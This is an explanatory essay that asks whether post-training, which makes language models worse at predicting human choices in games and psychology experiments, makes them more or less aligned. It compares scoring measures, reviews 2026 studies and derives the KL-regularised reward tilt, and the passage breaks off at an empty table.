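# When post-training lowers descriptive accuracy, is the model more or less aligned?

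## What do "descriptively accurate" and "aligned" mean for a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives every possible next token a probability. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers build chatbots in two steps. They first train a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model. They then put the base model through post-training, a series of further stages that turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The result is a post-trained model.

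Post-trained models are often worse than their base models at predicting what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found this in three model families on a large collection of psychology experiments. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found it in bargaining and other multi-round games, though post-trained models predicted better in one-shot games and simple lotteries. Because many researchers call post-training "alignment", the result sounds like a paradox in which alignment makes models less aligned with people. How much of the paradox is real depends on what "accurate" and "aligned" mean, and both words have several meanings in this literature.

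### From predicting text to giving answers

Developers train a base model to minimise its log loss. At each position in the training text they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. Suppose that texts with a given opening continue in way y with frequency p(y), and that the model gives that continuation probability q(y). The expected loss is then

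−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) is the entropy of the continuations, the part of the loss that no model can remove, and KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The model therefore does best by reproducing the true frequencies. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) relies on the same property for a different purpose, to train models whose written statements of confidence help a reader make good forecasts.

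These frequencies come from text, which is a skewed sample of the world. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the example of bananas. Language models tend to describe them as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Even a perfect base model would inherit this kind of skew.

Post-training happens in stages and changes what the developers optimise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the overall effect with one prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences.

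Post-training usually starts with imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model on them with the same log loss as in pretraining, counting only the answer tokens. The model still estimates a distribution, but it is now the distribution of answers that somebody chose as helpful, which can differ a good deal from what people at large would write.

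In preference tuning, which comes next, people or models standing in for them compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Lambert stresses that preference tuning grades a whole response, whereas imitation works token by token. Each grade applies to a single response, not to a distribution of responses. The reward alone is highest when the model always gives the best-scoring answer, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The strength of that penalty controls how far the probabilities shift.

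The newest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, documents all three stages in this order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which follows the same models checkpoint by checkpoint, reports that their reinforcement learning stage has no penalty for diverging from the earlier model. Lambert describes more elaborate recipes since then, in which laboratories train several specialist models and distil them into one, using nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

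Post-training changes what a language model's probabilities mean. When a base model puts 30% on "yes", it estimates that about three in ten such texts continue with "yes", whereas a post-trained model's 30% is how often it will answer "yes" itself. In reinforcement learning terms, the model has become a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes the fine-tuned model as still a model of human text, only slightly skewed towards whichever of the likely next words users and raters would most approve of. Later measurements suggest that the change is more than slight. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models and found them consistently worse at next-token prediction, even on the kind of chat data that post-training targets. Further training on the test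 domains did not close the gap. The paper proposes that a model needs its own next steps to be predictable in order to write a long, coherent answer, whereas a model of other people's text has to keep all the uncertainty in that text.

### One question, three models

In a hypothetical example, 60% of a group of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question and 40% answer no. Three models then answer the same question. Model A says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" the rest of the time. Model B says "yes" 99% of the time. Model C always replies "about 60% say yes".

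One common yardstick is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answers in common. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Model A scores 0, and Model B scores ½(|0.60 − 0.99| + |0.40 − 0.01|) = 0.39.

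The other yardstick is log loss again, this time on people's answers. Draw one person at random from the group and charge the model for the probability it gave to that person's answer. The expected loss is

A: −0.6 ln 0.60 − 0.4 ln 0.40 ≈ 0.673 nats

B: −0.6 ln 0.99 − 0.4 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.85 nats

Almost all of B's loss comes from the people who say no, each of whom adds 4.6 nats. An even split, which contains no information about the group, would have a loss of 0.693 nats, so B does far worse than an even split even though it correctly predicts the majority answer.

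The order flips if each model must name one person's answer and is scored only on whether it is right. B then succeeds about 59.8% of the time and A only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Wagner and Abend make the same point with a biased coin. Someone who must call a single toss should always call the more likely side, and a model that reproduces the true odds will be wrong more often. They conclude that much of what researchers report as miscalibration in post-trained models is a category error, since rewarding a model for its best guess does not encourage it to spread its guesses out. Their argument holds for how to interpret the probabilities, but it doesn't help a user who needed the spread of answers.

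Neither measure works for C. Its reply is exactly correct, yet it puts almost no probability on the bare answers "yes" and "no". Using those two near-zero probabilities directly gives a total variation distance of about ½(0.60 + 0.40) = 0.5. Counting C's sentence as a further answer that nobody in the group gave raises the distance to 1, the worst possible. Both results occur in practice. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), a model before fine-tuning gave the listed answers so little probability that its distance stayed at 0.5 regardless of how people had answered. When the researchers instead sampled whole replies and grouped them, about 30% of the questions produced no reply that matched any human answer, and those questions scored 1.

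Log loss penalizes C even more. If C puts a probability of one in a million on each of "yes" and "no", its loss is 13.8 nats per person, and this loss grows without limit as the probabilities shrink. A common fix is to rescale the probabilities of the permitted answers so that they sum to one. For C, the rescaled probabilities would depend on the ratio of two tiny probabilities for answers it would almost never give. Shapira and colleagues, who do rescale, guard against this by dropping any pair of models in which either one puts less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the permitted answers. That rule would exclude C from the sample, leaving it without a score.

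We can fix this by scoring the distribution that C's sentence states. "About 60% say yes" becomes 0.60 for yes and 0.40 for no, so C gets the same score as model A.

| Model | Total variation distance | Log loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| A: "yes" 60% of the time | 0 | 0.673 |
| B: "yes" 99% of the time | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| C, scored on its behaviour | 0.5 or 1 | 13.8 or more |
| C, scored on its stated estimate | 0 | 0.673 |

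### Four kinds of descriptive accuracy

A model's descriptive accuracy is how well its outputs or probabilities match reality. Researchers measure at least four separate things under that heading.

Factual calibration applies to questions with a right answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, which is that a model should be right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. To measure confidence in free-form answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many replies to one question, group those that mean the same ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and take the largest group's share of the replies. Training with log loss encourages calibration in a base model. If the model were right on only 60% of the questions where it was 70% confident, it could reduce its loss by giving its most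 likely answers slightly less probability, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should already have made such an easy improvement. But calibration doesn't guarantee that a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that is 60% confident on every question and right on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

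Tests of individual prediction measure how much probability the model gave to what a particular person did. Binz and colleagues compute log loss on single responses from the transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants. Shapira and colleagues correlate the model's predicted probabilities with 10,050 decisions in games. In both cases the model is given the instructions and whatever the person has done so far, and can use them to make its prediction.

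Population matching compares how often a model gives each answer with how often a named group, the reference population, gives it. It ignores which person gave which answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) uses total variation distance for this comparison, with reference populations such as Democrats, Republicans, women and men in American surveys. A model can match a group well and still predict its members poorly. Suppose that half of the 60/40 group says yes with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. Model A and a model that can tell the halves apart both match the group as a whole perfectly, but model A has an expected log loss of 0.673 nats, against about 0.47 for the other model.

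A stated estimate is a distribution or a confidence that the model puts into words when asked, as C does. Meister and colleagues treat it as one of three ways to read a distribution from a model, along with token probabilities and thirty sampled answers. The results depend heavily on the method. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tests, scores simulated and stated distributions separately on nine tasks. Models that do well at one generally do well at the other, and most general-purpose models come closer to the human figures when they state the distribution than when they simulate it. Models built to imitate experimental participants are an exception. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranks second at simulating the distribution and last at stating it.

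These kinds of accuracy can also conflict. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which roughly 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat, and 10% were unsure. To match the population, a model must answer "flat" in about one conversation out of ten, but a factually calibrated model can't give that answer a 10% probability of being true. A stated estimate avoids the conflict, because "about 10% of American adults say the Earth is flat" is true and doesn't imply any doubt about the Earth's shape.

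### Senses of "aligned"

In writing on AI safety, "aligned" usually describes a relation between an AI system and somebody it serves. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) summarises the usual view of alignment as getting an agent to act on the intent of its principal, the person or company that directs it. The paper argues that this is a poor guide for a whole society, which it sees as held together by ways of settling conflicts among people who continue to disagree. It proposes asking instead whether a system's conduct is appropriate to its setting.

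Intent is only one candidate for what an AI system should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), the standard philosophical treatment, considers several. A system that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Following intentions avoids this problem, but people can intend harmful or ill-informed things. Revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, provide plenty of data to learn from, but people choose things that hurt them, hold preferences about how others should live, and come to want less when their lives are hard. Preferences corrected for ignorance and bad reasoning may still be cruel. Following a person's interests leaves open how to weigh them against other people's. Gabriel ends with values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, and with the problem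 of finding principles that people who disagree about morality could all accept as fair.

Gabriel argues that what people do or believe does not settle what anyone ought to do, because people may be mistaken. He concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". If he is right, a model can depart from human behaviour without being any less aligned in the moral sense. But he also holds that a system needs a good grasp of preferences and culture to understand what a request means, and that in practice developers can only align a system with some set of beliefs about value, which they must first find out. His argument therefore counts only against making imitation of people the goal, and a model may still need to know what people do.

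In practice, training is only loosely tied to values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that "value alignment" has come to mean turning the preferences people demonstrate into a reward and maximising it, and that the research seldom defines values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

Behavioural scientists use "alignment" differently. Binz and colleagues use "behavioral alignment" to mean similarity between what models do and what people do, including mistakes, and they note that this is related to but distinct from the safety sense. By this standard, a model that falls for a trick question that fools most people is better aligned than one that solves it. Meister and colleagues use "distributional alignment" to mean matching the spread of views in a group. The motive may be scientific,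 to simulate a survey, or political, to keep one set of opinions from dominating.

Shapira and colleagues use "aligned" as a plain label for any model trained beyond next-token prediction, typically through imitation and preference tuning, regardless of the result. Their paper's title is therefore a claim about a procedure, and a reader can accept it without deciding whether the procedure achieved its aim. Such loose usage is widespread. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment from the main archive of language-processing research. When annotators tried to record each paper's goal for model behaviour, their most common label was "underspecified". Many papers also left unclear whose judgement should count.

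The senses of "aligned" diverge widely on the 60/40 question. If alignment means resemblance to the group, A is the aligned model. If it means doing what the user intends, the answer depends on the request. A user who asks how opinion divides wants C's sentence. A researcher who is piloting a questionnaire and needs simulated respondents wants A, and a hundred copies of C's correct sentence would be useless to her. She needs steerability, a model's ability to take up a perspective faithfully on instruction. If the prompt names no group or purpose, the model gives its default behaviour, and somebody has to choose a standard for that. Ranking the three models in Gabriel's moral sense requires knowing what the question was. If it asked whether tea is better than coffee, B's 99% matters little. If it asked whether some form of cruelty is acceptable, the 60% describes the group's opinion but doesn't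 justify a model answering "yes" any of the time.

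## How much worse do post-trained models predict what people do?

The two 2026 studies behind the apparent paradox scored predictions differently. Shapira and colleagues used correlation, and Binz and colleagues used log loss. Both found that post-trained models predict worse overall, but their results differ on simple, one-off decisions. Post-trained models predict those better by correlation, but apparently not by log loss.

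### Games played over many rounds

Shapira and colleagues assembled 120 pairs of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from 23 families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Both members of a pair come from the same developer. The 10,050 decisions that the models had to predict come from four kinds of game:

- In bargaining (1,788 decisions), two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. If they never agree, both get nothing.
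- In persuasion (3,180), a seller who knows whether a product is good sends a message to a buyer, twenty rounds in a row. The seller earns money on every sale, so the messages mean little unless the buyer can compare them with the seller's record.
- In negotiation (1,182), a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to trade with somebody else.
- In repeated matrix games (3,900), two players each choose between two options, ten times over. One of these games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. The other is the Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

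The prompt contains the rules and everything that happened up to the decision. It ends with a data record that breaks off just before the decision word. The researchers read the probability the model gives each permitted word as the next word, and rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. If "accept" has a probability of 0.45 and "reject" has 0.30, the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. The model generates no text, so the method works the same way for a base model and a chatbot.

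For each model and each kind of game, they computed the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the decisions, coded as 1 for acceptance or cooperation and 0 for refusal. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons, and its post-trained counterpart did in 22.

| Setting | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
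| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The chat template does not explain the gap. Post-trained models normally receive their input in this format, which uses markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Base models won five times as often as post-trained ones when both models in a pair received the same plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat template, which was new to the base models.

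Rewording the prompt made little difference either. Some versions asked the model to act as a selfish player, an expert in behavioural economics or someone going with a gut feeling. Across ten wordings in bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. When the prompt told the model to predict what a participant decided, base models won by 105 to 3, which makes it less likely that post-trained models lost because they were giving their own decisions instead of forecasts. The base models do depend on the half-finished record, though. With looser endings such as "Answer:", the probability they gave to the permitted words fell from about 90% to below 10%.

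The headline ratio also depends on which comparisons count. Testing 120 pairs on four kinds of game gives 480 comparisons, of which 235 pass both the 80% rule for permitted answers and a requirement that at least one model reach a correlation of 0.3. Post-trained models win about one in eleven of those 235, but without the filters they win 100 of the 480, or about one in five. The p-value for the main result is below 10⁻⁴⁰, but it wrongly treats the comparisons as independent. Qwen models account for 97 of the 235, and some post-trained models appear in two pairs. Base models also won the majority of comparisons in each of the seven largest families, which is more reassuring than the p-value.

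A count of base-model wins doesn't show their size. In persuasion, the base version of MiMo-7B correlates with human decisions at 0.36 and the post-trained version at 0.31. In bargaining, the correlation for Llama 3.1 70B drops from 0.39 to −0.27, so the post-trained model tends to give a higher probability of acceptance to offers people rejected than to offers they accepted. Each comparison counts as one win. The median gap is wider among larger models. In bargaining, it is 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. Between the same size groups, it grows from 0.35 to 0.43 in negotiation and only from 0.04 to 0.11 in the repeated matrix games.

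The winning models are not especially good predictors. When the researchers raised the minimum correlation from 0.3 to 0.5, only four comparisons remained. Part of this is unavoidable because a single yes-or-no decision is partly chance, so even someone who knew each player's exact probabilities could not reach a correlation of 1. Still, in the typical bargaining comparison, the base model predicts moderately well and the post-trained model has almost no predictive skill.

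### Where post-trained models predict better

In the first round of a game, before the players have any history, the pattern reverses. Post-trained models predict people better than base models by 61 comparisons to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models predict better by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Only the bargaining reversal is clear by itself. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to post-trained models more than a quarter of the time in negotiation and about a fifth of the time in persuasion.

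Shapira and colleagues then tested settings with no history, starting with 2,416 one-shot matrix games, in which two players each choose once. These games included about 93,000 human decisions. Post-trained models predicted people's choices better in 57 comparisons and base models in 14, a ratio of 4.1 to 1, and post-trained models did better in all twelve types of game. The researchers also tested 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent. One lottery might pay $10 with a 60% chance and $2 otherwise, and the other $7 with an 80% chance and $1 otherwise. Between 28 and 31 people answered each question. Post-trained models predicted better in 62 comparisons and base models in 28, a ratio of 2.2 to 1.

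To explain the reversal, they compared the predictions with game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. In other games, some equilibria require players to randomise. Suppose each player in a Battle of the Sexes gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other's favourite, and 0 for missing each other. In one equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. The other player then expects 2/3 × 1 from giving way and 1/3 × 2 from insisting, which are equal, so neither player gains by switching.

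For each one-shot game, the researchers calculated how often a player would choose a given option in equilibrium. People's actual choices correlated with these equilibrium frequencies at 0.62. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with them at 0.41 on average, and base models' predictions at 0.28. The post-trained model was closer to equilibrium than its base model in 59 of 76 pairs.

### The case for a normative bias

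Shapira and colleagues infer from these results that post-training gives models a normative bias. People who rate answers favour conduct that is cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so the model learns to predict conduct that people endorse. This improves its predictions when people follow the norm, as they roughly do in one-shot games, but worsens them once a game has a history and people start to bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. The researchers reject the rival explanation that post-training simply damages the model's abilities, because such damage should lower performance everywhere, including in one-shot games and lotteries.

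The argument against general damage is persuasive, but the evidence for a pull towards norms is weaker. People's choices correlate with equilibrium at 0.62, so a model that gets better at predicting people in these games will usually move closer to equilibrium too, whatever the reason for its improvement. On average, people track equilibrium more closely than either kind of model does. A sharper test would be to check whether post-trained models err towards equilibrium in the games where people depart from it.

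"Normative" can also mean either what people approve of or what game theory recommends, and these can conflict. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, raters presumably approve of cooperation, while game theory recommends defecting. The explanation based on raters uses the first sense, but the measurement uses the second. Post-trained models won 57 to 14 on one-shot games of the dilemma type, which is compatible with a pull towards either norm or neither.

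Models' own choices between gambles provide more direct evidence of a pull towards theory. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared open models with people and with a simulated rational chooser called "economicus". When the prompt spelled out the gambles, the choices of four reasoning models correlated with one another at 0.98 or more and also correlated strongly with the rational chooser's. Both the reasoning models and the conversational models resembled people fairly weakly. The reasoning group included versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, while the conversational versions of those models fell into a separate cluster. This suggests that training to reason through problems contributes to the pull, perhaps more than training for raters' approval does. However, the models were choosing for themselves, and a model could choose like the rational chooser and still predict other people well.

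Another possible explanation for the reversal is that the prompt includes the person's earlier decisions from the second round on. Base models are trained only to continue text, so they may be better at continuing that pattern. Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the dialogue history, but it left at most five usable pairs. They leave open whether the base models' advantage comes from modelling the opponent, using the history or the novelty of long games. They also point out that one-shot games are textbook material, so post-training may reinforce answers that were already common in the training text.

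Every participant in the multi-round games was also playing against an AI model or a strategy taken from one. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, the opponent had a human name such as Alice, and nobody told the participants that it was a language model. In the matrix games, the experimenters said that the opponent might be a person or a machine. People who believed they were facing a person probably behaved much as usual, but they were still reacting to a machine. Studies of people playing each other over many rounds would show whether the base models' advantage holds in games between people.

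### Twenty-six million responses from psychology experiments

Binz and colleagues studied the question with a much broader dataset, Psych-201, which they built through a public call to researchers for data. It contains 25,906,599 responses from hundreds of experiments. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, with the instructions, the stimuli and every response in order. In one transcript, the participant has to press E if a word exists in English and R if it doesn't, and wrongly presses R for "seaplane". A model does well on that trial if it gave R a reasonable probability, and badly if it gave nearly all the probability to E.

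They scored models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. To compare a post-trained model's log loss with that of its base model, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They calculated d separately for each experiment and then averaged it. The loss was larger after every kind of post-training:

| Type of post-training | Average d |
|---|---|
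| Instruction tuning | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Vision (adding image input) | 0.07 |

These effects are small by the usual conventions. If both models' losses followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the post-trained model exceeded a random loss from the base model about 53% of the time. But the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. A small d can also occur when base models have much room to improve. The best model overall, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, had an average loss of 1.557 nats, equivalent to giving each human response a probability of about 21%.

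The gap is larger in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training now loses more of the base model's predictive accuracy, but base models improved over the same generations, so the newest chatbots don't necessarily predict people worse than the oldest ones did.

The gap appeared in every domain and was largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is a normative bias in which the norm is correctness. Psycholinguistics fits this idea less well, because its tasks, which include word associations and judgements of how similar two words are, often have no approved answer for a model to drift towards. The researchers explain the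 gap in this domain by saying that base models are models of language and that post-training pulls them away from modelling it.

Many researchers try to make a chatbot more humanlike by describing a person for it to imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by opening each transcript with a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, plus diagnoses and questionnaire results when available. This made almost no difference, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) to d = 0.02. The effect was just as small in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. One possible reason is that the rest of the transcript already contains many of the person's responses, which may reveal more about them than their age does. Personas might therefore still help when a model has no other information about someone.

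They also checked whether post-trained models predict worse only because they are less random, like Model B in the 60/40 example. If that were the only change, the model's most likely answer would stay the same, and so would its accuracy (how often that answer matches the person's). But accuracy also fell on a set of experiments with discrete choices, so post-training must also change which answer is most likely. The chat template doesn't explain the result here either, because the main results use plain transcripts and the post-trained models did even worse with their own templates.

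### Why correlation and log loss can disagree

Psych-201 includes the repeated matrix games and the one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used, plus many experiments on risky choice. But Binz and colleagues report that post-trained models predict people less well in every domain, with no sign of the reversal for simple decisions. They average results over whole domains, so the one-shot games might still be an exception within their domain. The difference in scoring could also explain why the findings differ.

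Pearson correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the outcomes. Adding the same amount to every prediction, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change it. Log loss depends on the probabilities themselves, so overconfidence raises it.

Overconfidence can come from something as simple as a change in scale. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out the standard rule by which a language model turns its internal scores into probabilities. If option i has score uᵢ, its probability is

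P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature. With two options, the log of the odds is the difference between their scores divided by τ. Cutting τ to a quarter therefore multiplies the log-odds by four. The order of the options stays the same, but the favourite gets far more of the probability.

Suppose that in four lottery problems, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of people choose the riskier option. One model has learned these shares exactly, but the log-odds it predicts are four times too large. Another always predicts close to an even split and gets the majority choice wrong in two of the four problems.

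| | People | Sharp model | Timid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 80% | 99.6% | 60% |
| Problem 2 | 60% | 83.5% | 40% |
| Problem 3 | 40% | 16.5% | 60% |
| Problem 4 | 20% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Correlation with people | | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Log loss per choice | | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The sharp model has a clearly higher correlation but a worse log loss. Like Model B, it does worse than an even split (0.69). Most of its loss comes from problems 1 and 4, where one person in five does something to which the model assigned almost no probability. Dividing the sharp model's log-odds by four would give a perfect prediction.

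If post-trained models resemble the sharp model on simple decisions, both studies can be right. Post-training would then improve predictions of which lotteries people find attractive but overstate how much people agree. This cannot fully explain the accuracy result in Psych-201, because making predictions more extreme without changing their order cannot lower accuracy. But that result pools many kinds of experiment, so post-trained models could rank options correctly for lotteries, while overstating agreement, and rank them wrongly in other experiments.

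The prompts differ too. Shapira and colleagues presented each one-shot game and each lottery by itself, whereas a Psych-201 transcript includes the person's earlier responses in the same session. Even a one-shot game can therefore come with a record of how the person played previous games, and such records favoured base models in the multi-round games. The studies also used different targets. For the simple decisions, Shapira and colleagues correlated predictions with the share of people who chose each option, while Binz and colleagues scored every response separately. Fitting one temperature to each model and rescoring it would show how much of the disagreement comes from overconfidence, and removing the earlier responses would show how much comes from the person's history.

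Overconfidence explains little of the results in multi-round games. Sharpening predictions keeps them in the same order, so it can hardly turn a correlation of 0.39 into one of −0.27. At least in bargaining, some post-trained models are wrong about which offers people will accept.

### Evidence from the second half of 2026

Later studies have also found a loss of accuracy outside experiments and games. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested seven matched pairs of base and post-trained models on what people wrote next in five collections of dialogue, including Reddit threads, conversations with chatbots and bookings. They compared how predictable the human text was to each model with how predictable the model's own output was. The two should be about equal if a model has captured how people write, and for base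 models they nearly were. For post-trained models, their own text was highly predictable and human text much less so. The two kinds of model had different prompts, and the post-trained ones were told to simulate the user, but the result agrees with the log losses in Psych-201. On opinion surveys the answer depends on the task, since Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found base models better at simulating respondents and post-trained models generally better at stating the distribution of responses.

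Comparisons of released models cannot show which part of post-training makes them worse at predicting people, because developers change the objective and the data together, and much of the data now comes from other models. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, separated the two by training Qwen and Llama models on forum answers that people had written and voted on. They weighted all answers to a question equally in one condition and gave popular answers more weight in others. The more weight they gave popular answers, the less probability the model assigned to human answers it had not seen. DPO on pairs of the same human-written answers had a similar effect when it started from a model already fitted to them. Post-training can therefore make models worse at predicting human answers even when people wrote all the post-training data.

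The same experiment also complicates the case for a normative bias. Yuan and colleagues reversed the weights to favour unpopular answers, then shuffled them at random among the answers to each question. The likelihood of unseen human answers fell in both cases, and after shuffling it fell at least as much as before. A model can thus become worse at predicting people without moving towards anything they approve of, so the rise in log loss across Psych-201 is weak evidence for a normative bias. The case for one has to rest on the direction of the errors.

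Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, question the method that both of the main studies share, in which a model reads a person's real history and predicts only the next step. They object that the model's own choices never affect what happens next. A transcript may state that "you previously chose option A" when the model would almost certainly have chosen B. Each new trial starts from the person's real history, so small errors that would accumulate over a full game disappear. Cao and colleagues instead let AI agents play through 25 psychological tasks and score their actions with small neural networks trained on human play. Giving an agent a memory raised its score, but mainly by making its choices more predictable, not more human. The main studies' results still hold as measurements of prediction, but a base model's lead at predicting the next move may not carry over to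 simulating a whole session.

A model that sees a person's past choices might also score well just by noticing that the person keeps pressing the same key. Earlier papers had reported that models trained on such transcripts keep most of their accuracy when given only the past choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this on more experiments by replacing the details of the stimuli and feedback with placeholders but keeping the choices. The models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and fell below chance, so they had relied on the content of the task and not only on habit. However, these were base models further trained on human choices. Masking the same details for ordinary pairs of base and post-trained models would show whether the base models' lead in Psych-201 comes from understanding the tasks or from following the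 person's habits.

All the matched comparisons use open-weight models, because the companies that make the strongest closed models don't release their base versions. *BehaviorBench* does test closed models on human games and surveys, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, both post-trained, stand out on its leaderboards. General-purpose models like these predicted the average response more accurately than models built to imitate people, but they underestimated how much people differ. Without the base versions, nobody outside the companies can measure how much accuracy these models lost in post-training. A researcher who needs predictions may still do better with one of them than with a weaker open base model, particularly if the average matters more than the spread.

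## Why does preference tuning change the distribution a model learned?

In preference tuning, developers usually balance a high reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best balance has an exact formula, which shows how a preference shared by 60% of raters can become an answer the model gives 99% of the time. The formula doesn't explain why some models lose most of their variety earlier, during imitation training.

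### The reward tilt

Write π₀(y) for the probability of answer y under the starting model, which in practice has usually been through imitation already, and π(y) for its probability under the new model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become, and the sum averages this over the answers that the new model gives. The result is large if the new model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave. With r(y) as the reward for answer y, developers look for the π that maximises

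J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a small β lets the reward dominate. Some papers use the inverse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), for example, plots results against λ = 1/β, where a large λ means a weak penalty.

Dymetman also gives a short proof of the optimum. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

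The products π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to 1, but dividing them by their sum Z gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z is the same for every π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when π equals π*. The best model's probability for each answer is therefore the old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that this reward tilt is also the optimum for DPO. For any two answers, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β).

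### From 60% of raters to 99% of answers

To turn comparisons into rewards, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The log-odds of preferring a to b are then r(a) − r(b). If 60% of raters prefer "yes" to "no", the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The tilt multiplies the starting odds of "yes" by 1.5 when β is 1 and by 1.5¹⁰ (about 58) when β is 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal model outputs "yes".

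| Starting model says yes | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
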